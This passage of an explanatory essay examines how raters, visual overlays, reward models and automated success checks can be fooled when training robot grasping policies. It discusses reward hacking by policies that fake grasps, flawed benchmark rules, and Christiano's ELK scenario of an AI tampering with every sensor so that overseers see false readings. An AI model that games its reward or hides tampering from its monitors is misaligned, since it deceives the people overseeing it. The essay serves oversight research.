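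Drawing a shadow on the table directly below each object can recover depth. If the earlier front camera is raised to 30 cm above the center of the ball, still pointing horizontally, and the ball is on a table 100 cm ahead, the ball's center appears 800 × 30 / 100 = 240 pixels below the middle of the image. A hand on the same line of sight but only 75 cm ahead is 22.5 cm below the camera, so it also appears at 240 pixels and covers the ball. The tabletop is 33 cm below the camera, so the ball's shadow appears at 800 × 33 / 100 = 264 pixels and the hand's at 800 × 33 / 75 = 352. The shadows are 88 pixels apart even though the hand covers the ball.

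The same shadow is nearly useless if the hand stops 1 mm short of the ball, because the shadow moves by only about a quarter of a pixel. A label giving the gap as 1 mm or a contact dot that stays gray would make the failure obvious.

The designer also has to decide whether objects can hide the marks. If the software adds a line to the scene as a solid object, a hand in front of the line covers part of it, so the rater can see that the hand is nearer. But the hand can also cover a contact dot. Marks painted over the finished picture are always visible, but a ball's outline painted across the back of a hand may make the ball seem to be in front of it. Dashed lines for hidden parts, as in technical drawings, would probably reduce the confusion.

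An overlay can also combine values. In the earlier example of a weak grip, a bar could show the 1.05 N that each finger applied against the 1.18 N needed to accelerate the ball toward the shelf, so the rater would see that the grip was too weak before the ball slipped. A program could sometimes use the same numbers to decide success without a rater, so overlays make most sense for tasks where success is easier to recognize than to define.

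### How a white line can show depth

OpenAI says it added the white lines to help raters estimate depth, but it doesn't explain what the lines marked or how the researchers positioned them. In general, a line at a known place in the scene can reveal depth in two ways. First, a hand hides part of the line only when it passes in front. Second, the rater can compare the sizes of other objects with the line. In the first camera example, a 1 cm line beside the ball would look 8 pixels wide, and the hovering finger, at about 11 pixels, would look too thick next to it.

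Lines that stay fixed in the scene can be drawn without the simulator's record of where the hand and ball are, and an engineer could get much the same effect on a physical robot with tape on the table. Drawing a line that follows the hand or ball requires that object's position at every moment.

### What drawn cues do for robot operators

Studies of robot operators have tested comparable cues, although, as with extra camera views, the results may not carry over fully to raters.

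In a 2021 experiment, people controlled a robot in the same room and tried to position its gripper above an object before grasping it. Augmented reality, which draws virtual marks over a person's view of the real scene, gave them one of three cues: a circle, extensions of the gripper's fingers, or colored circles that matched a real color map. People succeeded most often with the plain circle, and they were faster with it than with the color matching, the most complex cue. They were more successful, faster and more certain when they were closer to the workspace. When the object's pose was clear, they were more successful and more certain but slower.

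People's confidence seemed to depend more on distance than on the cue, even though the cue affected how often they succeeded. A project that chose an overlay by asking raters which one made them most confident could therefore choose badly. The results only compare the cues with one another, so they don't show how much any cue improves on an unaided view.

The same research group tested simpler and more advanced cues in *Assisting Manipulation and Grasping in Robot Teleoperation with Augmented Reality Visual Cues* (2021). According to a follow-up, *Does One Size Fit All?* (2022), participants felt the cues improved their depth perception but also had some negative impressions. Arevalo Arboleda reports in *Towards a Human-Robot Interaction Design for People with Motor Disabilities* (2022) that redesigned cues made picking up and placing objects more accurate.

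The follow-up had one participant, a woman with multiple sclerosis. She couldn't see the cursor she needed for the controls, and the system often failed to recognize her voice. She said she couldn't perform the task at all, yet her answers gave the system a usability score of 82.5 out of 100. She ignored the depth cues until the researchers asked about them, and then found them helpful. Her difficulties came from the controls, not the cues, so the case is weak evidence on whether the cues work. But her high score for the system is a good reason to test an overlay on clips with known outcomes instead of relying on raters' opinions.

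Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li (2022), in *Comparison of Haptic and Augmented Reality Visual Cues for Assisting Tele-manipulation*, did compare cues with an unaided view. Eight people used a robot arm to grasp a small wooden block while watching video. In some trials they had no extra cues, in others the hand controller vibrated, and in others the video had an overlay. The overlay showed the direction and distance to the block, and a height bar turned red when the gripper got too close to the table. Averaged over three starting positions, the errors per trial were:

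| Error | No cues | Vibration | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting the block | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Hitting the table | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.47 |

The overlay nearly eliminated collisions with the block, but people still hit the table in almost half the trials, even though the height bar was on the screen. Lin and colleagues suggest that drawn cues work best for something the operator is already watching, and that vibration is better for warnings. Contact marks for raters may therefore work better on the fingers than in a corner of the screen.

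People may also choose to turn off the cues that would reveal a failure. In *Human Preferred Augmented Reality Visual Cues for Remote Robot Manipulation Assistance*, Unni Krishnan, Lin and Li (2023) let 18 people choose cues for four levels of robot autonomy. When people controlled the arm themselves, all 18 wanted detailed warnings about the obstacle and a cue showing whether the gripper was in position to grasp. When the robot did the whole task and people only supervised, which is closest to a rater's role, 15 wanted no obstacle cue and 14 wanted no cue about the target. They expected the robot to handle those parts. A rater can't assume that, because the rater has to judge whether the robot handled them.

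Participants' choices moved closer to those of experienced operators during the study. Suggestion may partly explain this, since participants made their final choice after using the cues the operators recommended. But the recommended arrows also had a measurable benefit, as they significantly shortened participants' hand movements when they controlled the arm directly.

### What the designer forgets and the rater stops watching

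Raters can't see a value that the designer leaves out of the overlay unless the video shows it. A designer thinking only of the 2017 hand might draw the distance between hand and ball. That would reveal hovering, but it wouldn't distinguish a firm grasp from a hand pressing the ball against the table. Contact dots wouldn't reveal the weak grip, although the simulator has the numbers needed to show it. The designer can add more marks, but each one takes up space and attention. In the study of cue preferences, most people whose robot helped with precise movements turned off the target cue, partly to reduce clutter.

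A rater with a few seconds per comparison may also read the overlay and stop watching the video. Suppose both contact dots turn green and then the ball visibly slides out of the fingers. A rater with only the video would probably notice, but one who looks mainly at the dots may not. The extra information would then make the judgment worse, which the earlier derivation allows for raters who don't use a new signal coherently. Lin and colleagues warn that visual cues can crowd the picture and distract people, though they didn't measure this directly. Their overlay also displayed "Grasp completed" at the end of a successful grasp, which would practically give a rater the answer.

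A project could measure how much raters rely on the overlay by including clips where the overlay looks right but the video shows a failure. If raters approve many more of those clips with the overlay than without it, they are judging the overlay instead of the behavior.

The simulator's record of contact can also mislead. Simulators commonly save computing time by checking for contact between simplified shapes instead of the detailed ones on the screen. If the simplified fingertip extends 1 mm beyond the visible one, the contact dot can turn green while the picture shows a gap. Many simulators also let objects overlap slightly and calculate the contact force from the overlap, so a policy might learn to wedge its fingers into the ball in a way no physical hand could. In both cases the overlay accurately shows what the simulator calculated. That may be good enough if the policy will only run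 in that simulator, but if it will control a physical hand, raters may be approving grasps that won't work.

### Physical robots have only estimates

On a physical robot, some of the state is still easy to get. Sensors in the arm measure its joint angles, and software can use those angles to calculate the gripper's position even when the gripper is hidden from every camera. *Augmented Reality with Multi-view Merging for Robot Teleoperation* (2020) describes a display that tracks the gripper and draws a virtual copy of it wherever something blocks the main view. Users liked the display in preliminary tests.

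The ball has no joint sensors, so software has to estimate its position, usually from camera images. Unni Krishnan and colleagues used printed markers for the camera to recognize, but a hand that covers a marker hides it from the camera too. Dierks (2020), in *Visual Cues*, instead trained a vision system to recognize objects and estimate their poses without markers. One of the cues was a copy of the grasped object on the surface below it, much like the shadow in the example above. The estimates were precise enough in good conditions, but their quality varied so much with the object's orientation and occlusion that Dierks judged the system too unreliable for real use. People did well in a small test of the robot controls, but that test left out object recognition and its errors.

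Occlusion can make the overlay wrong just when the rater most needs it. If the software can't detect the ball as the hand closes and defaults to placing it between the fingers, it will draw a successful grasp whether or not there is one, and the outline will look as certain as before. Fading or removing the outline when the estimate is poor would be safer, and would also give the rater a reason to click "can't tell".

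Another option is to draw what a depth camera measures without identifying the objects. *Augmented Reality-Enhanced Robot Teleoperation for Collecting User Demonstrations* (Gong, Zudaire and colleagues, 2025) reports that a live point cloud improved operators' task performance by 28%, but only five people took part. The researchers mounted the depth camera at an angle so that the gripper would block less of its view. Their software also filled small gaps in the measurements, so a rater might not see where readings were missing.

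### Teaching an image model what the simulator knows

Engineers can also use a simulator's exact state only during training. They train a reward model to predict the simulator's output from ordinary pictures, then give the model pictures from a physical robot. In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) tested this on 24 simulated tasks, such as opening doors and pushing buttons. Their model takes two camera images, one from the gripper, and a written goal, and returns a single score.

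The training resembles learning from raters' comparisons, with the simulator in the rater's place. The simulator calculates the true reward for two moments of a task. If the first is better and the model scores them s₁ and s₂, training reduces

log(1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂) / τ)),

where τ is a constant that Krack and colleagues set to 2. The loss gets smaller as the better moment's score rises above the other's. Unlike a rater, the simulator can't mistake hovering for a grasp, so the labels are correct even when the hand covers the ball.

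For tasks with no reward formula, human raters could supply the comparisons instead. They would judge simulated clips with an overlay. The model would have to receive the same clips without it, because a physical robot couldn't provide the overlay later.

On new recordings of the training tasks, the model ranked pairs of moments correctly more than 80% of the time when their true rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure is somewhat inflated because Krack and colleagues used the best camera setup and wording for each task. Accuracy fell for larger differences, which should have been easier to rank. They explain that two moments can look similar but have very different rewards, and that the model can't identify the exact frame in which an object slips from the gripper, which is a serious weakness for judging grasps.

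Krack and colleagues also suggest using the gap between two scores as a measure of confidence, partly because something may block the cameras. After they calibrated the model on part of the test data, its stated probabilities were off by an average of 4.3 percentage points with one method and 0.1 points with another. But they measured this on ordinary pairs and didn't test whether confidence falls when the view is blocked. The average error could be low even if the model is overconfident on blocked pairs. Suppose one pair in every 500 is blocked, and the model is 95% sure on those pairs but right only half the time. They would add at most 0.09 points to the average error.

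In the grasping case, confidence might not fall. If 95% of the training pictures with closed fingers and a hidden ball came from real grasps, a well-calibrated model should assign about a 95% probability that such a picture is better than a visible failure. A policy that later learns to close its fingers without the ball would produce pictures that look the same, so the model's confidence would not change.

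Even when trained with exact state, the model gives the same score to a real grasp and a fake that look identical, as did the earlier reward model that had only the front view. The model can only use visible clues that usually accompany a real grasp, such as how far the fingers have closed, and a policy may learn to produce the clue without the grasp. Krack and colleagues acknowledge this limit and point out that a model with memory, or one that sees the whole recording, could do better. For example, it could lower its estimate if the ball later rolled out from behind the hand.

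Their experiments with policies don't test how well the model resists fakes, because the main reward came from the simulator's own record of success. The model supplied only a bonus for progress,

bonus = γ × (next score) − (current score),

where γ, the discount factor, is usually slightly below 1. A hand that moves in front of the ball may gain a bonus when its score rises, but it gets no further bonus for staying there and never gets the simulator's reward for success. Most of the eight tasks needed either this bonus or a hand-written progress reward before a policy could solve them, and one task remained unsolved. So the model's scores can make learning easier, but on a physical robot the success signal would have to come from somewhere else.

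It is also unclear how well the scores carry over to new tasks and to physical robots. The model had learned to judge drawer opening, but when Krack and colleagues tested it on drawer closing, its ranking accuracy fell from 93% to 51%, about the same as guessing. They attribute much of the drop to the simulator's reward for closing, which is mostly all or nothing. They also tested the model on recordings of a physical arm picking up a cube, but had no true rewards for these, so they could only check whether the scores looked reasonable. The recordings were expert demonstrations, so it is still unclear how the model would score a real hand that only appears to hold the cube.

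## Automated success checks beside human judgments

An automated success check judges whether the task succeeded, whereas an overlay leaves that judgment to the rater. One kind of check is a rule, a short program that reads the simulator's state and tests conditions such as the ball's height. The other is a learned success classifier, a model trained on labeled recordings to recognize a finished task from video. A classifier is often more practical on a physical robot, where a rule would have to rely on sensors or estimates.

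Both kinds can judge every attempt the policy makes, whereas raters see only a small share.

### A rule for grasping and what it omits

For the hand and the ball, a simple rule is

success = (h ≥ 5 cm) and (F₁ > 0) and (F₂ > 0),

where h is the height of the ball's lowest point above the table, and F₁ and F₂ are the forces that two of the fingers exert on the ball. The rule rejects a hand that hovers in front of the ball and fingers that stop a millimeter short. But it has several gaps:

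- It doesn't require the hold to last. A ball that bounces up and brushes both fingers passes for an instant.
- It doesn't require a grip. A ball lying on top of two outstretched fingers passes, and so does one that two fingers pin against a wall.
- It doesn't test whether the grip can survive the next movement, so the weak grip described earlier passes.
- It ignores the rest of the scene. The hand may have knocked a glass off the table on its way to the ball.

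An engineer can add a condition for each gap, but each new condition may reject attempts that people would accept. For example, if the task is only to get the ball off the table, people may accept balancing it on two fingers.

### Exact state, wrong rule

A rule can also be perfectly accurate but measure the wrong thing. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to stack one Lego brick on another. The arm learned nothing when they rewarded only the finished stack, so they added smaller rewards for reaching the brick and for grasping it. Their rule counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, which they said was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick".

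During the design of these rewards, one version measured height from the wrong point on the brick, which led to the brick-flipping that Krakovna and colleagues described. The same mistake is easy to make with the ball. If the rule tracks a mark on the underside of the 6 cm ball instead of the ball's lowest point, rolling the ball half a turn along the table raises the mark by 6 cm and passes the 5 cm test.

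Even with the correct reference point, a brick can satisfy the height rule without being held. A brick flicked 5 cm into the air stays above 3 cm for about 0.13 seconds, or two to three steps of the simulation that Popov and colleagues used. Their agent collected reward at every step, so a flick would have earned much less than a steady hold. But if an attempt ends as soon as the rule is satisfied, a flick counts as much as a hold.

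### How often benchmark rules are wrong

Many benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare policies, end an attempt at the first success. In *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the success rules of three such benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. A language model read each task's instruction and code and proposed up to four situations in which the rule might give the wrong answer. The same model then built those situations in the simulator and ran the original rule. A second model, which was not given the code, judged the outcome from pictures taken by several cameras.

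The audit found 61 defects in 49 of 142 tasks. Forty defects made the automated check accept failures, and 21 made it reject successes. Two people independently reviewed the defects and agreed with all 61. The other 93 tasks may also have defects, since the audit tried only a few situations for each.

Some of the faulty rules left out part of the task, such as one that counted a bottle as shaken once the robot had lifted it. Others relied on indirect evidence. Several RoboTwin rules checked the command sent to the gripper instead of the position of its fingers, so one counted a computer mouse as placed on a stand while the gripper still held the mouse 21 cm above it. Another rule rejected a cup that was standing on its coaster after the arm had moved away, because the gripper's last command was 0.7 and the rule required more than 0.8.

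Even the simulator's record of contact was unreliable. In tasks such as ringing a bell, the simulator registered contact across an air gap of up to 2 cm, and the rule accepted it.

Song and colleagues then repaired the rules and used the original and repaired versions to score the same attempts by existing policies. The table shows the results for all 50 RoboTwin tasks. The last column is calculated from their figures on the assumption that the repaired rules are correct.

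| Policy | Success, original rules | Success, repaired rules | Original successes reversed | Real failures the original rules accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 93.9% | 90.8% | 3.4% | 35% |
| LingBot-VA | 93.1% | 90.0% | 3.3% | 31% |
| Evo-1 | 68.3% | 65.5% | 5.8% | 11% |
| X-VLA | 64.9% | 61.6% | 6.2% | 10% |
| π0.5 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 10.2% | 8% |

These errors hardly matter for comparing policies, because the rankings stayed the same. They would matter more for training. The two best policies have few failures left, but the original rules counted about a third of those failures as successes, so training a policy on those rules would not penalize them.

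The errors also cluster in a few tasks. On the bell task, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20% under the repaired rule. π0.5 lost all its successes there, while LingBot-VA kept all of them. On the other two benchmarks, the repairs reversed up to 12.5% of a policy's successes (RoboCasa365) and up to 13.0% of a policy's failures (RoboDojo). Those figures cover only tasks with known defects, so the rates for the full benchmarks are probably lower.

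The repaired rules measure the force between gripper and object, test only what the instruction requires, and require success to last one second. They still accepted all 1,233 expert demonstrations that Song and colleagues used to test them. An audit takes about 18 minutes per task and costs about $0.78 in model fees, so it is practical to run before any training. But it can only find defects that the language model checks for.

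How a check treats shortcuts can matter far more than this. In June 2026, METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success.

### Learned success classifiers

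Robometer, the reward model that misidentified the wrong drawer as the right one, is also a success classifier. It takes a video and a written instruction, and estimates the robot's progress and the probability that the task is done. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained it on more than a million recordings, including many failures (*ROBOMETER*, 2026). They also trained it to pick the better of two videos, which let them use failed attempts without labeling how far each one got.

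Training on failed attempts seems to have helped. On recordings from new scenes, a version trained only to estimate progress scored successes 0.08 higher than failures on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning from comparisons widened the gap to 0.24, and adding failed attempts widened it to 0.32.

Liang and colleagues then used Robometer to detect success while training a physical robot to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. An attempt ended when Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeded 0.6, or after 240 steps. For comparison, they ran the same training with RoboReward, an earlier model that scores attempts from 1 to 5, and counted a 5 as success.

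| Model | Real successes marked as success | Failures marked as success | Policy's success rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 | 55% |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 | 85% |

RoboReward produced all 45 false positives, often by giving full marks when the robot moved some object other than the bowl. The policy trained with RoboReward still improved from its starting success rate of 20%. In a second task, the robot had to put corn in a pot and then put the lid on. RoboReward often gave full marks when the corn landed near the pot, and its policy stayed at 20%, while the one trained with Robometer reached 70%.

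The developers ran these tests on their own model, and the zero false positives come from a small sample. Training lasted 10,000 steps, and each attempt that Robometer didn't mark as a success took 240, so at most 41 attempts can have failed. Zero false positives in 41 failures is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 7%.

Robometer did much worse on a broader test with 100 recordings of seven tasks. Averaged over the tasks, it missed 23% of the failures and rejected 30% of the successes. RoboReward missed 31% and rejected 37%. GPT-5-mini, a general model, never rejected a success but missed 80% of the failures. Song and colleagues cite a similar result from another benchmark, FailBench, where the best vision-language model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures) of 0.77. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer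 can't sense contact forces or the stability of a grasp, so it may miss a bad grip until the object visibly slips.

### Scoring the movement instead of the picture

In *Dream2Reward*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to lower the scores of failed attempts that look successful by rewarding movement instead of appearance. Their model doesn't decide whether the task is done. It learns only from successful demonstrations. Given the last few frames and an instruction, it predicts how a numerical summary of the image should change over the next half second.

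Call the predicted change v and the actual change u, and let m be the size of the smaller one divided by the size of the larger. The reward is

reward = cos(u, v) × m − 0.3 × (1 − m),

with a lower limit of −1. The cosine is 1 when both changes point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. A change in the right direction but half the expected size earns 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35. If the image doesn't change at all, the reward is about −0.3. A hand that parks in front of the ball would therefore lose reward for as long as the model expects the arm to move, whereas a score for apparent progress could stay high.

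Zhang and colleagues compared Dream2Reward with Robo-Dopamine, Tan and colleagues' progress model, on two simulated tasks. Policies trained with Dream2Reward almost always succeeded by the end, while those trained with Robo-Dopamine solved neither task. The researchers also measured reward hacking on one of the tasks, closing a microwave door, by rescaling each model's reward to run from 0 to 1 and subtracting the policy's real success rate. Late in training, the absolute gap was 0.001 for Dream2Reward and 0.222 for Robo-Dopamine. Among the 20% of policy snapshots with the highest reward from each model, the real success rate was 100% for Dream2Reward and 0.5% for Robo-Dopamine.

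The policies that Robo-Dopamine scored highest almost never closed the door. But this result comes from one task, and Robo-Dopamine used only one camera, although it works better with several. Zhang and colleagues didn't rerun Robometer in this experiment.

They did compare all three models on 400 recordings of physical robots. Dream2Reward scored a random success above a random failure 95% of the time, Robometer 93% and Robo-Dopamine 41%. The first two figures are hard to interpret because 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from a trained policy. A model that could only distinguish human control from the policy's, and otherwise guessed, would also reach about 93%.

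Results from training on physical robots are more modest but more convincing. Across four tasks, policies succeeded in 34.5% of 200 trials with Dream2Reward, 28% with Robometer, 22.5% with Robo-Dopamine and 17% with no reward model. Dream2Reward still depends on the camera, so a fake grasp that moves like a real one on screen earns the same reward.

### Combining the check with the rater

Suppose the rater passes 10% of failed grasps and the check passes 5%. If a grasp counts only when both pass it, the share of failures that get through is

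0.05 × q,

where q is the chance that the rater passes a failure that the check has passed. If their errors are independent, q is 10% and only 0.5% of failures get through. If every failure that fools the check also fools the rater, q is 100% and 5% get through, so the rater adds nothing. Requiring both to pass is the same as letting either one veto.

A veto also rejects some real grasps. Suppose the rater rejects 8% of them and the check rejects 10%. The table compares the options when errors are independent and when they coincide as much as possible. In the last row, a careful second look settles each disagreement and is wrong 2% of the time.

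| A grasp counts if | Failures accepted: independent | Failures accepted: coinciding | Real grasps rejected: independent | Real grasps rejected: coinciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater passes it | 10% | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| The check passes it | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Both pass it | 0.5% | 5% | 17.2% | 10% |
| At least one passes it | 14.5% | 10% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Both pass it, or the second look does | 0.8% | 5.1% | 1.1% | 8.0% |

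Early in training, false positives usually matter more than false negatives because real grasps are rare. If 10 of 1,000 attempts are real grasps, the rater alone would accept about 99 failures and 9 real grasps. Requiring the automated check to pass as well would cut this to about 5 failures and 8 real grasps if the two make errors independently, but only to about 50 failures and 9 real grasps if their errors coincide.

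Letting an automated check veto a human judgment of success is less attractive when the check is poor. At Robometer's average error rates in the seven-task test, requiring both the check and the human to judge an attempt successful would accept 2.3% of failures if their errors were independent, but reject about 36% of real successes.

If errors are independent, a second look at disagreements avoids most of this loss and is needed for only about 14% of failures and 16% of real grasps. The second rater could see a longer clip or more camera angles. In ten of the RoboTwin defects, the success rule was met while the gripper still held the object. When Song and colleagues continued the simulation and commanded the gripper to open, the object ended up in the right place every time. A longer clip would show whether the policy releases the object or stops while still holding it. But a second look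 at disagreements would miss failures that both the rater and the check accept.

Another option is to show the rater the check's verdict and let the rater decide. This may well help a rater who would otherwise work alone. Suppose the check passes 5% of failed grasps and a rater working alone passes 10%. If raters who see "success" pass half of the check's false positives, and raters who see "failure" pass only 2% of the other failures, they accept 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 4.4% of all failures. These percentages are guesses. The drawback is that the rater's errors now follow the check's. If a grasp still needs both to pass, 2.5% of failures get through, five times as many as when the rater judges independently. It is better to record the rater's judgment first and reveal the verdict afterward, when it can prompt a second look.

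The choice of check also affects how often the check and the rater make the same mistake. A classifier that uses the same video as the rater is likely to misjudge the same blocked views. A rule that reads the simulator's state fails in different cases. When the simulator registers contact with a bell across a 2 cm gap, a rater may see the gap in the video. The rater is less likely to catch the error if an overlay draws the same contact on their screen, because they may believe the false reading.

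The reward model scores most attempts in place of the rater, so engineers would also have to apply the veto to its scores. The policy would then get credit for a grasp only when the reward model scores it highly and the check passes it. The reward model's errors would need to be independent of the check's.

Engineers can estimate how much the judges' errors overlap by running both judges on attempts known to have failed. Out of 100 such attempts, both judges should accept at most one or two if their errors are independent, and about five if their errors coincide. Engineers would have to repeat the test as the policy trains, because training favors the failures that both judges accept.

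## Why training can still find what the display leaves out

Suppose engineers test a display on 1,000 clips from an early policy: 300 real grasps, 699 obvious failures and one fake that looks real. A rater who approves the fake and judges everything else correctly is 99.9% accurate. If training then produces only that fake, the same rater using the same display is wrong every time. The test measured accuracy on ordinary behavior, but training favors behavior that scores well, and the rater scores the fake as highly as a real grasp.

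Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) build a general theory on a similar contrast in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They describe conditions under which random or simple behavior is safe and harm comes from an agent that is extremely good at maximizing a fixed objective. In one of their examples, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network just falls over. The theorems concern catastrophes caused by agents that know their environment well enough to choose the best possible plan, so the theorems don't predict what a simulated hand will do.

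One of their bounds does apply to ordinary raters. A learned objective can't contain more information about what people want than the message those people send. Training the backflip took about 900 comparisons with four possible answers each, so the answers carried at most about 1,800 bits. A richer display can make the answers more accurate, but it can't raise that limit.

### How long a search takes

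The following numbers are an illustration. Suppose a policy acts at random, and a share p of its attempts are fakes that pass the display. The chance that n attempts include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 5%, 14 attempts give an even chance of finding a fake. If a richer display exposes most of the fakes and lowers p to 0.1%, an even chance takes 693 attempts, about 50 times as many. At two seconds each, those attempts take about 23 minutes of simulated time. The backflip policy trained for about 70 hours of simulated time, enough for 126,000 such attempts. Even a fake that turns up once in 100,000 random attempts would have about a 72% chance of appearing in that time.

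Real training can find a fake more or less easily than random search would. A policy mostly tries variations of what it already does, so it may never try a fake that needs an unusual sequence of movements. One lucky fake also changes the policy only slightly, so the fake usually has to occur several times in training before the policy produces it regularly.

However, partial credit can lead training to a fake that random attempts would almost never produce. Suppose a fake takes ten movements and a random attempt gets each one right half the time. A random attempt will get all ten right about once in 1,024 tries. If the score rises with each correct movement, and training keeps each one as it appears, about 20 attempts are enough. A reward model may well give partial credit, for example by scoring the hand higher as it covers more of the ball.

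### When a fix holds

A display with a blind spot can still work, but only if a real grasp is easier for training to reach than any fake grasp that raters would still accept, or if it scores higher than those fakes.

Suppose an early policy makes a real grasp in 1% of its attempts, fakes one well enough to win approval in 5%, and visibly fails in the rest. If training simply makes approved behavior more common, five out of six approved grasps will be fakes. If a richer display cuts the approved fakes to 0.1% of attempts, ten out of eleven approved grasps will be real.

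But if the scores differ, an early lead may not last. In the earlier case, one real attempt in five ends in a visible drop and the fake always passes. Real attempts might start out ten times as common as fakes. If each round of training multiplies each behavior's share by its pass rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%, the fakes are ahead after 11 rounds and make up about 90% of the behavior after 20.

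This calculation leaves out two things that favor the real grasp. Practice may make it more reliable, which removes the fake's advantage. Training may also settle on the real grasp and stop trying alternatives, so it never reaches a fake with a slightly higher reward.

Engineers can influence both parts of the condition. Starting the policy from recorded demonstrations of real grasps makes success easier to reach. Requiring the hand to carry the ball at normal speed lowers the score of weak grips and hands that only hover.

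Engineers can also use a simulator to test the condition directly, by training a second policy that earns reward only when the display looks right and the simulator's record shows no grasp. If that policy finds a convincing fake sooner than an ordinary policy learns to grasp, the display is probably not good enough. If it finds none, that is useful evidence that the display is good enough, but not proof, because a longer search might succeed.

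### Valued qualities that the reward omits

A policy can also really grasp the ball but sacrifice something the display doesn't show, such as care around nearby objects. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what happens when a reward covers only some of the qualities a person values.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four amounts. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100.

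Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, diversity and community well-being start at 7, and none can fall below zero. The total is 16. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement quality raises both equally and takes resources from the other two. The total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to about 14, when the rewarded pair reaches 7.1 and the other two reach zero. Rewarding diversity as well would raise the final total to about 17, but community well-being would still end at zero.

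Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every omitted quality ends at its minimum. They also give conditions under which the damage has no limit. The key one is that, within what is physically possible, no gain in other qualities can make up for an unlimited loss in one. If an omitted quality can then fall far enough, the total value ends below any given level.

This depends on the assumptions that the person wants more of every quality and that the qualities compete for limited resources. The other assumptions are that the reward stays fixed and rises with each quality it includes, and that the robot keeps optimizing it as far as it can.

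Care around nearby objects fits these assumptions fairly well, because moving around a glass takes time that the hand could use to lift the ball. Firmness of grip fits less well, because a firmer grip also makes the visible lift more likely to succeed. Rewarding the lift should therefore improve the grip, at least until the ball stops slipping. A display can safely leave out a quality if the policy needs that quality to achieve what the display shows.

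The result also changes if the reward isn't fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, a person can gain value from the robot by updating the reward at regular intervals in response to the current situation, even under adversarial assumptions.

### Held-out and randomly placed sensors

A held-out sensor is one whose readings engineers keep out of training and use only to check the result. Training rewards a policy for behavior that looks right on the display, with no extra reward for fooling a held-out camera. If all the training data predates that camera's installation, the policy is unlikely to have adapted to it in particular. A faked success may still look right from the held-out camera, but only by luck or because both views have the same blind spot.

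Random camera placement applies a similar idea during training. Suppose a fake grasp looks right from a 30-degree arc around the ball and a real one from a 240-degree arc. With a fixed camera inside both arcs, both grasps pass every time. If engineers place the camera at random for each clip, the fake passes about 8% of the time and the real grasp 67%, so the real grasp scores higher on average. This may be why randomized angles stopped a policy from exploiting perspective in the student project by Fronsdal and colleagues. Randomized angles would do little to catch fingers that stop a millimeter short of the ball, because that grasp looks right from almost everywhere.

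Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 paper on the training method, replies to proposals like these in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*. ELK, or eliciting latent knowledge, is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows about things people can't see. In the standard example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through cameras, and the trainers also want it to learn to answer truthfully when asked whether the diamond is still there. But it could do equally well in training by predicting what a person would conclude from the camera footage and giving that answer. Christiano calls this a human simulator.

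Showing people the readings of held-out sensors may not rule out a human simulator. The system could predict every sensor's reading and then work out what a person would conclude from them all. This may not take much more computation. The system might notice the extra sensors, or infer from the trainers' past actions where they are likely to be. When it can't tell whether a sensor exists, it can assume that the person will see a reading from it.

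Another proposal is to install sensors at random and train a model to predict the reading of any sensor from its description. People could then ask it for readings from many sensors that nobody has built. Christiano objects that every training example comes from a real sensor, so if the model can tell which sensors exist, its answers about imaginary ones may be meaningless. A capable system might also find and tamper with every sensor in the room. The correct prediction for an imaginary sensor could then be a false reading, because the system would have tampered with that sensor too if it had existed.

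People could instead investigate afterward, for example by building an X-ray machine to check whether the vault is empty. But the earlier tampering may also affect the new instruments, and an AI system that helps design the experiment could use the experiment to tamper further. Thorough tampering may also be harder to expose. In Christiano's example, 200 steps of tampering take 10 steps to undo, while 1,100 steps take 100. A search for short ways to reveal tampering could therefore make the most thorough tampering look safest.

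A different approach is to look at near misses, since actions that tamper invisibly may closely resemble actions that tamper visibly. This seems promising for the 2017 hovering hand, which may uncover the ball if it moves a few centimeters sideways. Engineers could replay approved clips in the simulator with small changes to the hand's path and show raters the results. Christiano objects that some tampering may be so delicate that any small change stops it completely, leaving nothing to see.

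He says he is "only claiming that these failures are possible" and that the proposals may work in practice. He doesn't estimate how likely the failures are.

They seem much less likely for a simple grasping policy than for the systems he has in mind. A policy that receives only joint angles and the ball's position has no information about where the cameras are, so it can't search for a hidden one. The main risk for such a policy is that the audit camera shares the display's blind spot. His replies become more relevant when a system understands cameras, people and its own training.

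### Detecting tampered measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tested whether a model's own knowledge can reveal when several measurements are wrong at once. They built four datasets of text and code in which each example has several measurements of an outcome. The measurements always match the outcome in the trusted part of each dataset, but the untrusted part includes fake positives, where every measurement indicates success but the outcome is a failure.

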